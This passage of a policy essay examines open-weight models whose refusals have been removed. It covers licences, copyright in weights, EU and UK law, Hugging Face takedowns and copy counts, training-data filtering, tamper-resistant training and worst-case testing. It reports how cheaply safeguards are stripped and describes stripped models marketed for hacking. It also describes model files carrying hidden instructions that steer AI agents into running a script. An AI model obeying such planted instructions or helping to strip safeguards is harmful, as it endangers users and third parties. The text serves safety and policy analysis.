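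The facts were close to those of an ordinary fan patch. Worthplaying reported that Tecmo did not accuse the men of piracy, and that only players with a special chip in their consoles could use the designs. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought most of this was fair use, but no judge ruled on the question. The parties settled in May after more than four months of legal action (Jenkins, 2005, *Tecmo Settles Nude Patch Lawsuit*). One defendant's lawyer hinted that his client had paid nothing. Tecmo had also demanded the site's list of users, and neither side would say whether Tecmo got it.

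Tecmo had already won a similar case in Japan. A software company there had used a magazine's CD to distribute a tool that undressed Kasumi, a character in *Dead or Alive 2*, by swapping in a naked model from elsewhere in the game. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Tecmo wins "naked Kasumi" court case*, a higher court upheld the ruling against the company, which had to pay two million yen, then about £10,000. Unlike the designs on the American website, the tool came with a commercial product. Japanese law was also less favourable to the defendant than American law.

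One of Tecmo's American claims was under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids people to break a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, with some exceptions, or to supply tools for breaking it. This claim did not depend on whether the naked characters were derivative works. Many consoles block altered games, so a player may have to defeat a lock before applying a patch. A publisher could therefore have a claim over the unlocking even if a court thought the patch itself was fair use.

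### What model licences permit

People can alter an open-weight model without bypassing technical protection, and in most cases the developer has already given permission. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Developers had released 61.4 per cent of them under permissive licences borrowed from open-source software, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under the MIT licence.

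Both licences let anyone use a work for any purpose, change it, publish the result and charge for it. People who pass it on must keep the licence text and copyright notices, and under Apache 2.0 they must also say which files they changed. Neither licence excludes harmful uses. That is deliberate, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, rejects licences that exclude particular fields of activity.

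Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits modification, so it has no copyright claim against someone who removes the model's refusals. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI used the same licence for a smaller version of GLM-5.3. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models, the most common Chinese starting point for safety-stripped models, under Apache 2.0. The copyright permission in that licence is irrevocable, whereas a game publisher that has only tolerated a fan patch can later object to it.

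People who make fan patches usually have no permission to publish even a small part of the original game, whereas people who remove safety behaviour from an open-weight model often have written permission to publish the whole model.

Alibaba's licence for Qwen is permissive, but the company has also published a usage policy that restricts what people may do with the models. Chae and colleagues found that neither the models' documentation nor their licences mention this policy. They argue that Apache 2.0 does not allow such limits anyway, because it grants broad rights without conditions on use and lists everything that anyone who redistributes the work must do.

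Other developers write restrictions into the licence itself. Chae and colleagues counted 17.8 per cent of the 500 models in this group, including Meta's Llama models. Another 3.4 per cent were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy on prohibited uses. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the Llama licence limits commercial use by very large companies, bars people from using Llama to train competing models and excludes certain uses and places. Some open-source advocates object to all such terms because, as *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) explains, they contradict the freedoms that define free software.

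Restrictions of this kind mostly concern how people use a model. A typical licence forbids using it for crime, harmful content or academic cheating. A novelist who removes a model's safeguards and then uses it only for violent fiction may not break such a rule, unless the licence also forbids tampering with the safeguards. Someone who publishes the modified copy makes it easier for others to break the rule, but that is not the same as breaking it.

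### Whether anyone owns the weights

A copyright licence has force only if there is a copyright. If a model has none, people do not need the developer's permission to copy it, and the developer cannot punish them by withdrawing that permission. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that American law probably gives developers no copyright in their models' weights.

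Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, mainly because copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office refuses to register a picture that an AI model produced from a short description, because the person who wrote the description did not decide how the picture would look. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, where developers choose the data and methods but an algorithm sets the billions of individual numbers. American copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

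Developers could reply that copyright already covers object code, the ones and zeros of ordinary software, which people cannot read either. Henderson and Lemley answer that a machine derives object code from a program that somebody wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. Developers could also reply that they selected and arranged the training data, as an editor does with an anthology. But gathering everything available on the internet involves little creative selection, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that any rights in the collection would extend to the model.

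These are two scholars' arguments. Chae and colleagues agree that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright but note that no court has settled the question. A developer who had filtered the data by hand, or edited particular behaviours into a model, might persuade a judge that enough of the result was human work. Game publishers don't face this uncertainty. FormGen had registered its copyright in *Duke Nukem 3D*, and the Ninth Circuit addressed whether it owned the game in one sentence.

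The anti-circumvention law that Tecmo invoked would not help the developer of an open-weight model much either. Henderson and Lemley consider it of limited use to AI companies in general, and a developer who releases open weights has also put the file where anyone can copy it. The model's refusals limit the answers people get from it, but do not restrict access to the weights.

### Enforcing a licence by contract

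A developer without a copyright could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. Suppose Anna accepts a developer's terms, downloads its model, removes the refusals and uploads the result under a different licence. Ben downloads it from her page and uses it to write malicious software. The developer may have a claim against Anna, but it has none against Ben under its contract, because he never agreed to it. A developer that owned a copyright could enforce it against both of them.

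The claim against Anna is also uncertain. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are often unwilling to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a link and never clearly accepted. Federal copyright law also overrides state contract claims that are in substance copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on harmful use would survive this rule more easily than a ban on competition, because it protects the public and does not simply control copying. They add that AI companies have a reason not to test the question in court. Many trained their models on other people's websites, in some cases perhaps against the sites' terms, so a ruling that enforced strict terms of use could be used against them.

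As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although some had suspended accounts. No lawsuit against the maker of a safety-stripped model appears to have become public since. The developers' silence is weaker evidence of tolerance than game publishers' silence over fan patches. Nintendo had a strong claim over *Mother 3* and did not pursue it. Meta, which releases Llama under a restricted licence, may be quiet about altered models because it does not mind, cannot find the people responsible or expects to lose.

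Some officials have nevertheless treated licences as a safety measure. In 2024 an American government report on open-weight models raised the possibility of an agency approving licences before release, and a California law requires certain terms to accompany AI models. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that licences with rules on responsible use can express what a developer expects but cannot control later harm by themselves. Henderson and Lemley would prefer many private restrictions to be unenforceable, because companies can use them to discourage research and competition. They want legislators to decide which uses of AI are unlawful.

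### What public law says about altered models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. Someone who alters the model can also become a provider, but only if the change is large. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original. According to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold is meant to catch changes that significantly affect a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most powerful models. Someone who cannot find or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for others.

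Removing refusals will almost never reach this threshold. If money is used as a rough measure of computing, and a developer spent $30 million on the computing for a model, someone would have to spend about $10 million on altering it to become a provider. Anthropic's researchers used about $4,400 of computing in their first attempt to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, less than a two-thousandth of that. The threshold spares thousands of small businesses and researchers from rules meant for large developers, but it is a poor measure of danger in this case because a very cheap alteration can remove most of a model's refusals.

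A newer part of the Act applies to AI systems based on what they produce. The European Parliament announced in June that its members had approved a ban on "nudifier" apps (*AI Act*, 2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

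The ban also affects general-purpose image generators. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making such material. A company that removed those safeguards from an image model and sold access to it in Europe would therefore take a serious legal risk. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a hobbyist who uploads the same model for free, because the Act defines placing a product on the market in terms of commercial activity. The ban does not cover a chatbot that writes stories about invented adults after someone has removed its refusals.

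Britain has approached the problem through criminal law. Making or possessing indecent images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones, was already illegal. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, added an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. That wording plainly covers an image model trained for that purpose, but it fits a general chatbot without refusals much less well, even if a user might misuse it.

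American rules and proposals focus on the original developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The proposals in Congress to license open releases, which AI Frontiers described, would go much further. They would make it illegal to publish an unlicensed model, whether or not its safety behaviour had been removed. If the original model had a licence, the legality of publishing an altered copy would depend on whether the licence covered such copies.

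None of these measures makes removing a model's refusals illegal by itself. The European and British rules forbid tools that cause particular harms, which is close to the intermediate view. They do not yet treat a model that helps someone plan an attack in the same way.

### Who can forgive the harm

When Square Enix had the *Type-0* translation taken down, it was protecting its own sales. It could have let the fans carry on, and hardly anyone else would have had grounds to complain. A composer or voice actor who earns a royalty on each copy may also lose money, but the publisher normally bears most of the loss from a fan patch, so it is entitled to accept that loss.

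This makes a publisher's silence informative. If a company expects a patch to cost it £50,000 in sales and knows it could stop the patch, but does nothing, it has probably decided that lawyers and angry customers would cost it more, or that the patch will attract new customers. But if a safety-stripped model helps a fraudster take £50,000 from strangers, the model's developer loses none of that money, though its reputation may suffer. The developer's silence is therefore almost no evidence of how harmful the altered model is.

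The developer also could not excuse the fraud, even if it wanted to. Its licence can waive its own claims over copying and alteration, but not the claims of the people whose money was taken, who never dealt with the company. Those victims cannot use copyright to have the model withdrawn, because they do not own the weights. In a dispute over a game, the party that suffers the loss usually has the right to sue. With a safety-stripped model, the victims suffer the loss, and the developer may have only a weak claim. The American papers on liability suggest that the victims may be able to sue only the fraudster.

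Defenders of removal can fairly reply that a developer may have good reasons to permit changes to its model, and that this permission does not excuse everything people do with the model afterwards. This reply defends the developer's licence. It does not support the argument that stripped models must be acceptable because AI companies have let them spread, as publishers let fan patches spread, since the companies were never in a position to accept the risk for everyone else.

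A developer could instead try to object on strangers' behalf, through a licence that forbids harmful uses. Strangers might benefit, but they would have no say in the terms, and the company could drop those terms in its next release. This would also leave a few companies to decide what AI may do, which is Weidmann's complaint. Legislators have a better claim to act for people nobody can identify in advance, because those people can at least vote. But a parliament represents only its own country, and a file uploaded in one country can harm somebody in another.

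Where no third party is at risk, the developer's permission should be enough. Alibaba's licence allows someone to retrain a Qwen model to discuss Tiananmen Square. This may displease the Chinese government, but that is not an injury Alibaba needs to forgive. The case is different when a man uses an altered image model to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph. Whether to forgive him is her choice, and neither the developer nor the person who removed the safeguards can make it for her.

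## Whether takedowns or stronger safeguards can limit removal

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face decide what they store, so they can delete a model even if they own no rights in it, the developer's licence permits every alteration, and the possible victims have no legal claim. Developers can try to build models that would be of little use to an attacker even after the refusals are removed. So far, sites have rarely acted, and copies have often remained available after takedowns. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model has worked better than training it to resist changes, but helps against only some kinds of harm.

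### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. This wording is from *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a May 2026 record by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks websites' terms. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes another clause, apparently meant for Australian users, which requires them to take steps before uploading anything to minimise the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material.

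A model without refusals may write malicious code for anyone who asks without having been "designed" to, since its maker may have had novelists in mind. The Australian clause is broader because it covers what people could do with a file, whatever its maker intended. Taken literally, it would bar Australians from uploading most safety-stripped models. As ConductAtlas notes, Hugging Face also reserves the right to act against content outside its listed categories, so it could remove every such model without rewriting its policy.

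Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) sets out the company's general approach, which makes consent a core value. Users should consent to what they see, and people should consent to how the site's content represents their identities. This works well for pornography and faked pictures, but it helps less with a model that could plan an attack, because the user wants to see the plan and the plan need not depict anybody.

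Anyone can report a model, and the report opens a public discussion on the site, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The company can then delete the model or suspend the account. Hugging Face has also described milder steps, such as making a model less visible or asking its maker to restrict access.

### One model removed and others left

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same maker still offered another stripped copy of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. The maker claimed that this copy refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. The site also still hosted models that other makers advertised for attacks. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it generate working ransomware. Hugging Face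 did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

Perhaps someone had reported that model and no one had reported the others. In 2025 Hugging Face's head of communications told the publication Transformer that staff were always working to identify forbidden content, and asked people to report any they knew of. Staff can't inspect every upload on a site with more than 3 million models, but they could run the same kind of keyword searches that 10a Labs largely relied on to find thousands of models with their safety behaviour removed.

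The company may instead have objected to the marketing. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* explains that the site judges an AI project in context, including how its makers configure and promote it. Such a rule is easy to apply, but a maker can easily evade it by deleting the word "offensive" from the description and uploading the same weights again. The rule would still make the models harder to find for someone who searches for an attack tool by name.

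GitHub allows code that serves both attackers and defenders, but according to its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, it may restrict such code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an ongoing attack or malware campaign. If Hugging Face applied the same rule to models stripped of their safety behaviour, it would probably remove almost none of them, since nobody has publicly tied one to a serious attack.

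Hugging Face does act when a file endangers the person who downloads it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a security firm had found five pages on the site with malicious model files, at least four of them labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five. Its rules clearly prohibit files that infect the user's own computer, but may not prohibit a model that would help the user infect someone else's.

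### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would remain open and support open-weight models "from every model builder". Huang also listed safety among the things Nvidia could help improve, but did not mention altered models.

Nothing suggests that the agreement has changed the rules. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the content policy by its last capture on 21 October. Nvidia does not yet own Hugging Face, and on 4 December it still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The October removal therefore appears to have been Hugging Face's own decision.

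*DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. The department is concerned about competition, but the same control would also let Nvidia decide whether the largest collection of models with their safety behaviour removed stays online. Weidmann objected to this kind of corporate power.

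### Copies and the people who make them

A takedown removes only one of a popular model's many uploads. 10a Labs found that redistributors had made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original safety-stripped model. They publish the copies from their own accounts, so the copies stay online even if the site deletes the original.

Copies are spread unevenly across the models. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, an average of more than nine each. The remaining 3,279 originals average fewer than two copies each, and some presumably have none. Deleting a model may therefore get rid of it if it is obscure, but achieves very little if it is popular.

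10a Labs concludes that action against producers does not meaningfully reduce supply. Its own figures also support a more hopeful view, because three redistributors made 52 per cent of all the compressed copies. A site that wanted to reduce supply would get very different results depending on whose accounts it closed:

| Accounts closed | Effect on the 3,471 originals | Effect on the 8,164 compressed copies |
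|---|---|---|
| The producer with 192 originals | 6 per cent disappear | About 1,800 copies by other people remain |
| The 22 most prolific producers | 31 per cent disappear | Copies by other people remain |
| The three largest redistributors | Nearly all remain | 52 per cent disappear |

People who run models at home mostly want the compressed copies, so closing three accounts would inconvenience more of them than closing 22. It would also remove more unrelated models. One of the three redistributors has published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 are compressed copies in the survey. Hugging Face could avoid this by deleting individual files instead of the whole account.

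How long the shortage would last is uncertain. 10a Labs attributes the redistributors' dominance to partly automated systems, public request queues and teamwork, none of which requires rare skills. A volunteer could build a similar system and start with the most popular models, but the less popular ones might never get a new copy.

Something like a trial of takedowns has already happened. After 10a Labs had collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's account vanished from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, 11 per cent of the total. 10a Labs does not say whether the site or the owner removed it. It reports that copies of the models remain elsewhere, but not how many of the models survive this way or how easily people can find them. A count of those 936 models before and after the account vanished would be much better evidence than the average of 2.4, which measures how many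 copies people made, not how many survive.

A takedown on one site also doesn't remove copies from other sites. KIberblick found one of the infected files still available in the online library of Ollama, a program for running models at home, where it was listed with 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised the file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's entire contents. Sites could share lists of these fingerprints and block exact copies automatically. But any change to a file changes its fingerprint, so the lists wouldn't block a copy of the same model that a redistributor had compressed differently.

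### Five thousand models that moved house

The largest known takedown of altered models involved image generators. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people, which many users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. Payment processors had pressed for the ban, as they later did with games on Steam. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

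The ban may have made the models a little harder to find, but a public tool soon let anyone search the archive. Building the archive was easier than replacing a lost patch would be for a fan translation team, because the archivists only had to copy finished files before a deadline they knew about. A site could avoid this by removing the models before announcing the rule, but uploaders with legitimate models would then have no time to object.

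A few accounts had uploaded much of the archive, and Hugging Face could have closed them. Instead, it deleted some of the models that Transformer had reported and left those accounts open, and a further search soon found many similar models from the same people. Because Hugging Face made so little effort, the case is a weaker reason for pessimism about takedowns than it is usually taken to be. It mainly shows that a ban on one site fails when another site with millions of users accepts the same files.

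### Why convenience matters more than supply

Even an incomplete takedown could reduce use if the remaining copies were inconvenient to find. 10a Labs' data on applications built on safety-stripped models support this. Growth in these applications coincided with improvements to Ollama's library, which lets a programmer add a model with a single command, and not with the later surge in safety-stripped models. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14 per cent mention a direct download from Hugging Face.

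If these programmers are choosing whatever is easiest, developers of software for running models have more influence than the upload counts alone would indicate. Ollama could stop offering safety-stripped models in its library while still letting users load any file they already have. A security tester would lose a few minutes, but a careless programmer who only wanted a chatbot might use an ordinary model instead.

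The evidence for this is that the events coincided, but applications in general were probably multiplying in 2025 as models that run on home computers improved. The evidence also comes from public software projects, whose developers can choose other models and have little reason to persist. Someone planning a crime would persist for longer. Takedowns are therefore best suited to deterring impulsive or half-interested people, the same group AISI had in mind when it defended safeguards that experts can easily disable.

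### Locked scenes and missing scenes

Fans could restore the "Hot Coffee" scene with a small modification because Rockstar had left it on the disc. If a studio deletes a scene, fans must either find it elsewhere, as *Tokyo Mirage Sessions* fans did in the Japanese edition, or remake it, which takes artists, actors and much more time.

Safety training is like locking a scene in a game but leaving it in the files, because the model keeps the knowledge it gained in pretraining. Developers can do something closer to deleting the scene by removing dangerous texts from the training data before the model learns from them. The model may then agree to help with a weapon but have little useful knowledge to give.

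O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had tried to remove everything relevant to biological weapons. To filter hundreds of billions of words, they first searched for documents containing suspicious technical terms, then used a small AI model to examine those documents more closely. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model.

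The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. This avoided testing whether the models could give real instructions, but it makes the scores only a proxy for dangerous ability. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered ones, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models further on the missing subject. Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few dozen steps (a step is one update to the weights). The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text.

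An individual could easily afford the computing for this attack. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so the attack would need 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in less than nine hours. Getting the text is harder, since 300 million tokens would fill about 2,000 long books. The attacker has to find that material before training, just as fans have to find a deleted scene before they can restore it.

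### What filtering cannot keep out

O'Brien and colleagues found that, even without retraining, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example by a search tool. Adding a safeguard after pretraining helped against this, but none of their defences held when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

This weakens the protection but does not make it useless. A model that has to look things up can give its user only information the user could have found, although it may explain that information more clearly. Searching the internet also leaves records with other companies, so the user loses some of the privacy that worried Hadley. Specialists are best able to supply the missing papers, and they need the model's help least.

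Users can easily add to an image model what its developer left out of the training data. Many of the files that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face were small add-ons, each of which lets a general image model depict one particular person. The general model did not need to have been trained on pictures of that person, because anyone could make an add-on from a few online photographs and share it. Filtering a celebrity's face from the training data would therefore give the celebrity little protection. Knowledge about biological weapons is scarcer and harder to package, so filtering it out may be more effective.

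Hacking is hard to filter out of training data for a different reason. A model needs to understand programs and their faults to write good software, so there is no separate body of text to remove. A model can also learn to hack through trial and error during training, and filtering text cannot remove a skill acquired that way. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI rewarded GLM-5.3 during training for finding security flaws and did not set out to make it much better at exploiting them, but its exploitation score more than doubled.

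Training data has to be filtered before pretraining, so filtering can't change models that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues also used models that are small by 2026 standards, and a more capable model might use the remaining chemistry and biology to infer some of what the filter removed.

Developers could use the same method for political censorship. If DeepSeek had kept every account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests out of R1's training data, Perplexity would have had to train the model on that history instead of restoring access to it. People who hold the intermediate view should therefore judge a filter by whom it protects, as they would a refusal. A filter may be harder to judge because a model's lack of information about a subject doesn't show that someone chose to leave it out.

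### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers have tried to protect the refusals themselves. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. The developer wants a hospital or school to still be able to adapt the model to its needs, but an attacker to be unable to easily retrain it to be harmful.

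Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their method could withstand hundreds of steps of hostile training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat defences that had looked durable in the original tests. They warned that such tests can easily make safeguards seem stronger than they are, but did not conclude that the idea was hopeless.

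Safeguards that resist removal are hard to build, partly because a developer has to prepare for every way of altering the model, including ways that nobody has invented yet, and cannot update a copy that someone has already downloaded. An attacker needs only one working method and can try as often as they like. Copy protection on games has the same weakness, but a publisher needs it to last only through the first weeks of sales, while a safeguard against helping with a chemical attack has to last as long as the model is useful.

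By the summer of 2026, no developer of open-weight models had convincingly shown in public that its refusals could survive a determined attempt to remove them. Researchers had removed refusals even from a model with about a trillion weights, and volunteers had needed only days to remove them from GLM-5.3. There is no sign that the developers of these models had used the best tamper-resistant training, so these examples do not show that it fails, only that it is not yet a normal part of releasing a model.

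Stronger safeguards would also have drawbacks. A defence that stops people from removing one behaviour may hinder harmless changes, such as adapting a model to a neglected language. It could also have stopped Perplexity from removing DeepSeek's refusals about Taiwan. Hadley wants refusals that nobody can remove without ruining the model, and a government could want the same protection for refusals to answer questions it dislikes.

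### Testing as if the refusals were already gone

A developer that can't prevent removal can at least find out before release what a copy stripped of its safeguards could do. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025, using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They removed the larger model's refusals and also trained it to be as good as they could make it at two dangerous subjects, so that the result would be more harmful than anything most attackers could produce.

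For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biological material from the model's original training data, and browsing let the model look up what it lacked. Without web access, the filter would have been at its most effective. For hacking, they trained the model on exercises in which it had to break into practice systems.

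Neither altered version of gpt-oss did as well as o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its high-risk threshold. The altered gpt-oss was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI published the weights partly because of these results.

With such a test, the release decision does not depend on the model's refusals. If the worst version that skilled engineers can build is not dangerous, it hardly matters how quickly volunteers remove the refusals. OpenAI's test was also demanding, because few attackers have engineers as skilled as OpenAI's. But tools and training methods keep improving, so a model that was harmless in 2025 can become more useful to an attacker later. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and the result suited its interests. The test would be a safeguard only if developers kept the weights private when a model failed.

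As a precaution, Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 while its security partners tested the model. Customers could already use it through subscriptions that started at $18 a month, but the company could still watch for misuse and close accounts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

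The two-week delay added little more than a tenth to the time defenders already had, since AISI put open models at least four months behind closed ones in hacking. It could still help if the partners used the time to find and repair flaws in widely used software. Before the evaluation was complete, Z.AI had announced roughly when it would publish the weights, and it then published them. The delay therefore looks more like a head start for defenders than a test that the model could have failed. In July, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after opening the model to customers.

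Governments have begun to encourage earlier checks. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, including a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can decline to take part, and those outside the United States have less reason to agree. Cost is a weak reason to skip the simplest check, which is to try removing a model's safety behaviour. Anthropic's first attempt to do this to GLM-5.3 cost only a few thousand dollars, so Z.AI could have done the same during its two weeks and published what it found while the weights could still be recalled.
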